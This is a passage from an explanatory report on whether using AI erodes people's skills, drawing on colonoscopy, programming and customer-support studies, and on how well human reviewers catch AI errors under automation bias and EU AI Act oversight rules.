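Appiah's argument depends on how often the AI is available. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the endoscopists' unaided rates as 28.4% before and 22.4% after. A 20% improvement on 28.4% would be about 34%. On those figures, patients as a group would benefit if the doctors had AI for slightly more than half of their procedures, so his argument would easily hold in a hospital where the system rarely fails.

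However, the calculation combines separate studies and assumes that AI helps doctors whose own skills have declined as much as it helps other doctors. Margondai and colleagues also cite a randomised trial that found no benefit from this kind of AI. They also treat the decline in skill as contested, partly because the patients seen before the AI was introduced differed from those seen afterwards.

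Progress in AI is another argument for the adaptation position. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that AI will presumably become more reliable, so it will matter less if doctors lack the skills of earlier generations. How much it matters would depend on how likely the AI is to fail and for how long, how urgent the procedure is, and what alternatives remain. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation METR that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

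Those figures are mainly for software tasks that a model completes half the time. Margondai and colleagues note that the tasks are about a quarter as long if the model must succeed 80% of the time, and shorter still at the reliability that unsupervised work requires. A skill may therefore remain useful for some years after models first match the people who have it.

### What earlier tools did to people's abilities

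The best evidence for Appiah's history comes from calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Some researchers see this as a sign that technology builds a mental reserve.

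The findings on older adults only weakly support letting a particular skill go. People whose minds are declining may give up their computers, which would produce the same pattern. An accountant could also never develop dementia and still forget how to close the books. On a narrower skill, Margondai and colleagues report that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

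It also matters when people start using a tool. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) argues that calculators are broadly neutral for people who have mastered mental arithmetic but potentially harmful to children who have not, which is why primary schools restrict them. This supports letting experienced staff hand over a task sooner than trainees, but not hiring trainees who have never done the task.

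AI may also differ from earlier tools in what it takes over. Calculators and notebooks handled calculation and storage but left people to compose the argument, which generative AI can also do. Margondai and colleagues see this as a reason to expect a different outcome, but stress that it is still a hypothesis with early, limited support.

### Noticing a wrong answer

Calculator users rarely have to catch the calculator's mistakes. Someone who works with a model that is right 98 times in 100 has to find the two wrong answers, and anyone who argues for the adaptation position needs to show that people can do this after they have let the original skill lapse.

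People can check some kinds of work without being able to do it themselves. Anyone who can add can check an invoice's total against its line items without knowing how to extract data from a scan. A dispatcher can confirm that a delivery route includes every customer without being able to plan an efficient one. In these cases, checking is a different and much easier task than doing the work.

For other work, checking the AI requires the skill that the person has lost. A doctor can notice that the AI missed a polyp only by seeing the polyp. A clerk who never learned that gifts are an exception has no reason to question the model when it rejects one. The model's stated confidence may not help either. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models expressed 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right, though newer models may do better.

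Appiah describes an experiment in which people were better than an AI at telling apart similar species of birds, and people working with the AI did better than either alone. The AI was better at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people overruled it too often and made the results worse. Working together helped on the task where people had good judgement of their own.

He accepts the implication, writing that "collaboration presupposes competence", and recommends regular drills in which staff have to challenge the machine. This is close to the practice position, and the two sides now disagree mainly about which skills are worth the expense. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy conference paper, argues for protecting a class of "fundamental skills" and letting others go. On its account, using a robot vacuum cleaner is fine, but using a language model to write one's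 first academic essay is objectionable. An employer needs a narrower criterion, and a reasonable one is whether staff use the skill to catch the AI's errors.

Appiah also points out that not everyone has to keep a given skill. The US Naval Academy resumed basic training in celestial navigation because an enemy might jam satellite signals, and a few competent navigators may be enough to guide a fleet. An organisation could likewise keep a few specialists who can settle refunds by hand during an outage.

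A wrong refund decision is harder to cover this way because nothing signals the mistake, so a specialist is brought in only if the clerk looking at the case suspects it. Specialists could audit a sample of decisions and find mistakes the model makes repeatedly, but they would miss most isolated ones. The shop would also eventually need to train new specialists, who would need ordinary cases to learn on.

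## Does using AI erode skill?

Most studies of AI and skill record a drop in performance without establishing whether lost ability explains it. Suppose a clerk lets a model settle refund disputes for a year and then handles them badly on a day the model is down. The clerk may have forgotten the rules, which would be lost ability. The other explanations would not be. The clerk may know the rules but skim each case, having got used to leaving the careful reading to the model, or may be slow for the first hour and fine for the rest of the day.

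The evidence is stronger for learners than for experienced staff, because researchers can teach people something new in an afternoon and randomly assign who gets AI. Running the same experiment over ten years of someone's career would be very hard.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. AI systems mark suspected growths on the camera's video as it appears on the screen.

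Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported the Polish result mentioned earlier, a fall in the unaided detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI system. If about half the examinations took place in each period, a gap this wide would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such studies, though this calculation doesn't account for just 19 doctors having performed all the examinations.

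The result could have other explanations because the study had no comparison group of doctors working without AI over the same months. Margondai and colleagues describe other published objections, besides the differences between the patients in the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, so the study cannot rule out that a busier schedule made them hurry. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the result as a "signal", meaning that it can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm one.

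Norwegian data suggest how much the mix of patients would have had to change to explain the fall in detection. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable polyps in 56% of patients who came for a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 30% of patients with symptoms. If detection rates were similar in Poland, patients with symptoms would have had to replace check-up patients in more than a fifth of all colonoscopies to lower detection by six points. That would be a big change for any clinic, but a smaller one combined with hurried examinations could still explain much of the fall.

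### A Norwegian trial in three phases

Pedersen and colleagues designed their trial to test for both learning and deskilling. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas, which need laboratory confirmation.

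| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% of 678 examinations | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The experienced doctors did about equally well throughout. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that neither group gained or lost unaided skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026), a review published three months later, describes the research on deskilling as inconsistent and mentions "a prospective trial finding neither upskilling nor deskilling". This is almost certainly the Norwegian trial, which fits the description closely.

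The researchers calculated that they needed 688 examinations per group in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. The experienced doctors exceeded that, with well over 1,000 in each phase. Given the statistical uncertainty, their final detection rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, compared with 28% at the start. That range narrowly excludes a six-point loss like the Polish one but includes a loss of four or five points.

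The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because those who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few of the examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had repeated their first-phase rate, the group's rate would still have risen to about 35.8%. The group did only 476 examinations in the last phase, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer.

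This trial also had no comparison group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations about 17 months after their first ones, on average. If they would normally have improved over that time, a flat result could mean that AI kept them from learning. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 examinations, so these doctors may have had little left to learn.

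The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the researchers tested doctors at different moments. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while they were still using AI for others, and the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They point to an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the AI was on. A doctor with that habit could still recognise a polyp but would be less likely to look at it. A few weeks of work without AI might correct the habit, but a doctor could still miss polyps on the day the system failed.

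The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance about experts. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and in a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI's largest gain was in adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. Doctors could therefore have become worse at noticing the smallest growths without this affecting the Norwegian figures. That would also fit the Polish data, in which the detection of advanced growths did not clearly fall.

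Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors maintained their unaided detection rates after AI was introduced. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. But doctors may have improved through ordinary experience over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

### How sceptics weigh the evidence

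Margondai and colleagues accept that people often achieve more with AI than alone, but they are much less sure that using AI makes people less able to work without it. By their count, the field evidence consists of the contested Polish study, older aviation research, and some small or correlational findings. They contrast this with the large reviews of calculators and other earlier technologies, which mostly found benefits.

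Their caution is justified for some of the most widely quoted research. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. In the first session, 83% of those using the model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just produced. Other researchers have since published a critique of the analysis. Even if the figures are sound, failing to remember sentences that a machine wrote doesn't show that a person is unable to write an essay.

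Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey covered self-reported effort during the task and did not measure what workers could have done without AI. Margondai and colleagues also do not rely on a well-known 2011 finding that people remember less when they expect to be able to look the information up later, because parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate.

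Margondai and colleagues summarise the position in software engineering as "documented concern, causal evidence pending". That is fair for experienced programmers who might be losing skills they once had. But their discussion of deskilling leaves out the Norwegian trial and the randomised experiments on learners and short tasks, which are better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys.

### Fractions and reading after the AI disappears

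In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues report three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. They randomly gave some participants a chatbot for a series of fraction or reading problems. The chatbot already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could get them by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence.

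| | People analysed | Correct without help, AI group and control group | Skipped, AI group and control group | Correct among problems attempted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% | 71% and 83% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% | 79% and 83% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% | 83% and 90% |

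The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people using an unaided test at the start, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 17 points to six.

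The last column divides correct answers by attempted problems, which roughly separates effort from ability. In the second experiment, leaving out skipped problems narrows the gap from six points to about four, so people giving up may account for about a third of it. The share could be larger, because people who have lost interest may also type careless answers instead of skipping, or smaller, because the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

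The people without AI had just worked through eleven problems by themselves, while many of the others had copied answers, so part of the gap is missed practice. A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who have watched a machine finish a problem in seconds find their own work more laborious. That effect might be gone by the next morning, or it might build up with daily use. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two because the tests came immediately after the AI was removed.

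In the second experiment, scores on the final problems varied with how people said they had used the chatbot. Those who had mainly asked for answers got 65% right, and those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%, almost the same as the control group. The 37 people who said they had ignored the chatbot got 89%, 12 points more than the control group. AI assistance cannot explain that difference, because both groups worked without help. The people who chose to work alone were probably more able or more motivated. The same may be true of those who asked only for hints, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

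### Slower at logic puzzles, but no less accurate

The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* found less harm. Its 124 participants each had to put six objects in order from five clues. Everyone worked without AI at the beginning and the end. During the middle 20 minutes, one group still had no AI, while the other two could give up points to have it reveal an object's position. Each reveal took more points in one of these groups than in the other.

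In the final round, the three groups were equally accurate. The group that had been offered cheap AI help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for the group without AI. Comparing randomly assigned groups is sounder than comparing people who chose to ask for help with people who did not. However, many people who were offered help never asked for it, which would make an effect harder to detect.

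Most participants improved during the hour, including those who used AI. On a combined measure of speed and accuracy, the group with easy access to AI improved by about a third less than the group without AI, but that difference could easily be chance. If it is real, that group learnt more slowly but did not lose skill they already had.

### Learning a new programming library

Professionals have to learn again whenever their tools change. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recreated this situation in the trial described earlier. None of the 52 software engineers had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and the AI assistant could write complete, correct solutions.

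The engineers who used AI scored lower on the quiz afterwards, and the time they saved was small enough to be due to chance. Some spent several minutes composing a single question to the assistant. But AI did help people finish. Everyone who used it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 engineers without it ran out of time on the second.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. Even experienced engineers can therefore fail to develop a skill in a new subject if they use AI. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin believe is how they learnt. That would fit with the assisted engineers doing especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors.

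Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz and took about 19.5 minutes. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, nearly the same as the unassisted group, and took about 22 minutes. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own methods, so the figures do little more than justify a proper test of these methods.

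In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants used AI after being told not to, even when the researchers made the instruction more explicit. Shen and Tamkin switched to a different recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check. An employer who wants to measure staff's unaided skill would also need to supervise them during the test.

### Support agents who kept their gains

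Customer support provides the best evidence that AI can leave people more capable. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied agents who answered customers in text chats while an AI assistant suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems on average, and less experienced agents gained most. The economists also found that during outages, when the suggestions stopped, agents who had worked with the assistant were still faster than they had been before it was introduced.

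The agents seem to have learnt from the suggestions rather than come to depend on them, because they did not slow down when the AI unexpectedly became unavailable. They were doing real work and had not expected to lose the AI, so the study is a better guide to office work than a fractions test. However, it mainly measures how quickly agents handled familiar kinds of request, and an agent can get faster at those without getting better at diagnosing an unusual fault.

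In other studies, the benefit lasted only while people had the AI. Shen and Tamkin cite Wiles and colleagues, who gave non-technical consultants AI for data science tasks and compared it to an exoskeleton because the consultants lost their new abilities without it. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that AI improved people's performance on writing tasks such as performance reviews, but that they did no better on later tasks they did alone. In both studies, people failed to gain a lasting skill, which is different from losing one they already had.

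Support agents may have learnt more because of the form the help took. They already worked in the field, and all day they decided whether to use suggested replies to ordinary customers. Each suggestion was a worked example. A refund clerk could learn in the same way by reading the model's reasoning on a disputed gift. A clerk who sees only "pay" or "decline" has much less to learn from, and an AI agent that completes the whole case may leave the clerk nothing to read.

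### From minutes to years

The randomised experiments can show that AI caused people to do worse afterwards, but participants used it for well under an hour and took the test in the same session. Two other trials, cited by Liu and colleagues, suggest that the problem can last longer for learners. In Bastani and colleagues (2025), high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. In Barcaui (2025), undergraduates showed lasting deficits after coursework with AI. These results make a reasonable case that trainees who let AI do their exercises will learn less. A trainee's first years at work are more like a course than a specialist's career, so this evidence matters to employers who hire beginners.

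Following people for longer does not help much without a comparison group. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months, reaching 21 to 36 people each time. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Accuracy on the test problems ranged from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest, but this range shows the effect of difficulty and does not measure whether anyone's ability declined. Some participants also left between surveys, and others joined.

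The colonoscopy and support-agent studies are the most relevant evidence on experts because they observed people doing their real jobs. The Polish study gives hospitals a reason to check how well doctors work without AI while they are still using it on other patients. It does not show that doctors lose the skill permanently. The Norwegian trial makes a large, lasting loss after some months of use less likely, at least for polyps of 5 millimetres or more, but its results cannot be used to predict the effect of ten years of use.

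The evidence that covers careers comes from older forms of automation rather than modern AI. Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established model, and cite research by Casner and colleagues (2014) on pilots who rely on automated systems. Those pilots largely kept their manual flying skills, but they became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after a decade with automated software are another case.

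These older cases make it plausible that people lose some skill when they stop doing a task for years, but they don't show how much people would lose by relying on a language model. If office work follows the same pattern as flying, a refund clerk who had relied on a model for years would still know how to issue a credit but would have more trouble working out why an unusual claim had gone wrong.

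## Do people still catch the AI's mistakes?

A clerk who knows the refund rules well may still approve a wrong decision by the model. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes this mainly to competition from other tasks. Unanswered emails and phone calls pile up, but the model's decisions go through even if the clerk doesn't read them closely.

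Checking also brings little reward when the system is usually right. A careful clerk who takes two minutes to check each decision finds a mistake every 20 minutes if the model is wrong in 10% of cases, but only every 100 minutes if it is wrong in 2%. A clerk who approves everything saves that time immediately and may never hear about the mistakes, because some customers with valid claims give up and shop elsewhere. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors are costly, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

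Fewer mistakes also give the clerk fewer chances to learn what a mistake looks like, and a clerk who no longer settles disputes may lose some of the knowledge that checking requires. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out that people who judge well only with an assistant's help are the least able to tell when the assistant is wrong.

People can sensibly check an AI's work somewhat less, just as they don't redo a calculator's sums by hand. But they can't easily tell when they are checking too little, because they don't see the errors they miss.

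An early example among professionals comes from an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 applications. Recruiters given a less accurate AI aid did better than those given a more accurate one. A survey by Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, is consistent with this result, and it also found that people reported more critical thinking when they trusted their own ability. But surveys can undercount missed errors, because people who missed an error may not know they did.

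### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medicine has some of the best recent experiments, because researchers can plant a wrong diagnosis and see who accepts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered in *Trust or Verify?*. The 44 doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

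Doctors given sound recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18 percentage points. The flawed set had errors in only half the cases, so the difference on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the figures also seem to include some doctors who never looked at the bad advice.

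The trial had no group working without AI. One group had good AI help on six cases and the other on three, so part of the gap between them reflects missing help rather than misplaced trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, which missing help can't explain.

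Experience offers some protection against following wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment shows that specialists can follow bad advice on a task they know well, but it is a poor guide to how many errors go unnoticed in a clinic, because a real product that made mistakes this often would soon lose its users' trust.

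### Answering first and then looking

Advocates of practice want people to attempt a problem before they consult AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this order with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the doctor saw the AI's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

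| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was wrong in 92 cases, and doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, or about a third. Before they saw the AI's answer, they had been right in 48. Committing to an answer first did not stop doctors from abandoning 17 correct ones, although they might have abandoned more without that step.

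The doctors also rejected good advice, keeping a wrong answer 61 times when the AI had the right one. They gave a wrong final answer another 61 times when the AI was wrong. Making doctors more suspicious of AI could therefore cause as many errors as it prevents, unless they also get better at telling good advice from bad. The AI alone would have scored 87.5% on these questions, more than the doctors scored with its help. However, the questions came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data, so it might do less well with real patients.

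Citations helped doctors accept good advice but made bad advice more convincing. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the sources supported the AI. If they judged that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Doctors who already doubted their first answer may have been quicker to see support in a source. The gap is large, but measuring the effect of citations would require a trial that assigned them at random.

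### Checking an agent's work

An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces a result, so a reviewer has more to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, participants often remained highly confident after missing a silent defect, one that caused no visible failure. Their confidence did not adjust even after they saw the results of earlier rounds. A visible failure seemed to make people examine the next task more closely, but the effect faded quickly. When one correct task came between the failure and a silent defect, they resolved only 1 of 11 such defects. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewers may stay more careful for only minutes after a visible failure.

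A clearer display may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies. The last tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, so they would probably say the display worked, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Some professionals have been better at resisting wrong AI output. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake. That count includes only readings in which accuracy fell with AI, not those the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so pathologists may have caught well under 90% of the AI's errors.

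In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented statements) in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught them, and the cardiologists and model together made fewer errors overall. One hallucination was a feature not explicitly mentioned in the heart scan report. A cardiologist can find such a mistake by comparing the response with the report, which is easier than judging whether a plausible diagnosis is right.

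### How a better AI can let more errors through

Suppose a shop uses a model that gets 10% of refund disputes wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors. In 100 decisions, the model makes 10 errors, the reviewer catches 8, and 2 get through. The shop then buys a model that is wrong in only 2% of cases. The reviewer relaxes and catches only 30% of the errors, so 1.4 get through per 100 decisions, which leaves customers slightly better off.

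Later the shop starts selling subscriptions, which the new model handles badly, and its error rate climbs back to 10%.

| | Errors by the model per 100 decisions | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Better model, familiar cases | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |
| Better model, new cases | 10 | 30% | 7 |

The catch rates of 80% and 30% are invented, though the dermatology doctors' rate of about a third is close to the lower one. The drop has some support from research on visual search, which shows that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern among people who label images for AI systems.

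On familiar cases, the relaxed reviewer prevents only 0.6 errors per 100 decisions, which may not justify a salary. The reviewer is there mainly to catch errors when the cases change, but someone who misses 70% of errors does this poorly. If the original model's error rate would have stayed at 10%, the better model remains the better choice overall until new cases make up about 11% of the total.

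The shop could detect the change by recording how often the reviewer overrules the model. That figure would rise from 0.6 to 3 in every 100 decisions, even though the reviewer was no more careful than before. But the record would look normal if the reviewer did not know the subscription rules.

Adding reviewers helps only if any one of them can stop a decision. If two people each catch 30% of errors independently, at least one of them will catch 51%. A majority vote of three such people would catch only about 22%, because at least two would have to notice the same error. Similarly, in one of the image-labelling study's experiments, combining more people's judgements made the group miss more targets when only 10% of images contained one. The 51% and 22% figures also assume that reviewers catch errors independently, which is unlikely when colleagues see the same persuasive explanation from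 the same model.

### Training, accountability and explanations

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The trial in Pakistan is consistent with this, but all its doctors had the training, so it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

A 2023 experiment suggests that training people to use AI can backfire. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of 758 BCG consultants a business problem designed to mislead GPT-4, then a leading model. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to writing instructions for the model. The introduction taught them to get more out of GPT-4, which is different from learning where it goes wrong.

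General warnings that an assistant can make mistakes probably do little. *Verification Learning Theory* notes that such warnings give no error rate, and its model predicts a small effect that fades as users see the assistant being right.

A warning about a particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained doctors to see ChatGPT's recommendations with or without two additions. These were the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three models from different families. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Doctors who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly range from about 1 to 14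 points.

The result is promising for hospitals that intend to keep using AI, but the doctors may just have transferred some of their trust to the traffic light. The test was also easier than real use in one way, because the researchers planted the errors and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake, and the traffic light would then show green for a wrong diagnosis.

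In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A company could apply this by auditing a sample of each clerk's approvals. But a clerk with 400 approvals to finish by five o'clock will miss errors whatever the penalty. *Flow-by-Flow* stresses that even motivated supervisors can review only so much.

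Explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *AI as Teammate* cites a study by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which misleading AI explanations left medical students less accurate than having no explanation, and the students' confidence no longer matched whether they were right. An explanation is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to verify, such as a purchase date that the clerk can look up. A fluent argument for why a claim is invalid may persuade the clerk without giving them anything to check.

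Employers could also plant known errors in the work, as airport security does when it adds fake images of weapons to bag scans. Reviewers would then see errors more often and get some recognition for finding them. Employers could also measure what share of errors their staff catch, which most organisations can only guess. The planted errors would need to resemble the model's real ones, and someone would have to remove any that the reviewer missed before a customer received the decision.

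### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

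These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

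Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company could explain automation bias to its reviewers and give them a stop button without knowing what share of errors they catch. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so either can prevent a mistake.

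A shop's refund model would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only follows rules people have defined, even though people can defer to such software too. It is less clear how the Act would treat a program that a model wrote and a person approved.

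## How much work can be written as rules?

If reviewers miss many of a model's mistakes, an organisation may prefer to make the decisions using written rules instead. The oldest objection is that people cannot write down much of what they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi said that "we can know more than we can tell", and observed that learning the theory of the motor car cannot replace a driver's skill. Economists call this tacit knowledge. An experienced refund clerk may suspect on sight that a claim is fraudulent but struggle to explain which detail made them suspicious.

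David Autor brought the idea into the economics of automation in 2014. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* argues that machines are still far from replacing workers in tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense. It also describes a way round the problem by building machines that learn from human examples, inferring the rules that people apply without understanding them.

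Language models learn in roughly this way, but a shop that replaces the clerk's hunch with a language model has automated the tacit knowledge without writing it down as rules.

### What happened to the expert systems

In the 1980s, companies tried to write down expertise on a large scale in programs called expert systems. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts repeatedly and turned their answers into rules, which was slow and tedious. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, adds that the method assumed the rules already existed in the experts' heads. Any product could handle tens of rules and a good one hundreds, but few systems reached thousands.

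The market for expert systems had disappointed investors by the mid-1990s. Gill (1995), in *EARLY EXPERT-SYSTEMS*, notes that sales were predicted to reach $4 billion but came to roughly a tenth of that. Most of the early systems Gill studied fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Many of the abandoned systems were short-lived because users didn't accept them, the developers left, priorities changed, or the company struggled to move from building the system to maintaining it, rather than because of poor performance or poor returns.

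Gill studied only systems that had been built, so the data cannot show how many projects failed because experts could not explain their reasoning. But the findings suggest that writing the rules down is only part of the difficulty. Someone also has to understand the rules well enough to change them after the people who wrote them have left.

### Rules from records

With AI, an expert doesn't have to explain everything. Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds for 30 days, but in 2,000 settled disputes its clerks nearly always refunded gifts up to 60 days after purchase. The clerks may never have mentioned this because it seemed obvious. A model could find the pattern in the dispute records and draft it as a rule for a manager to approve.

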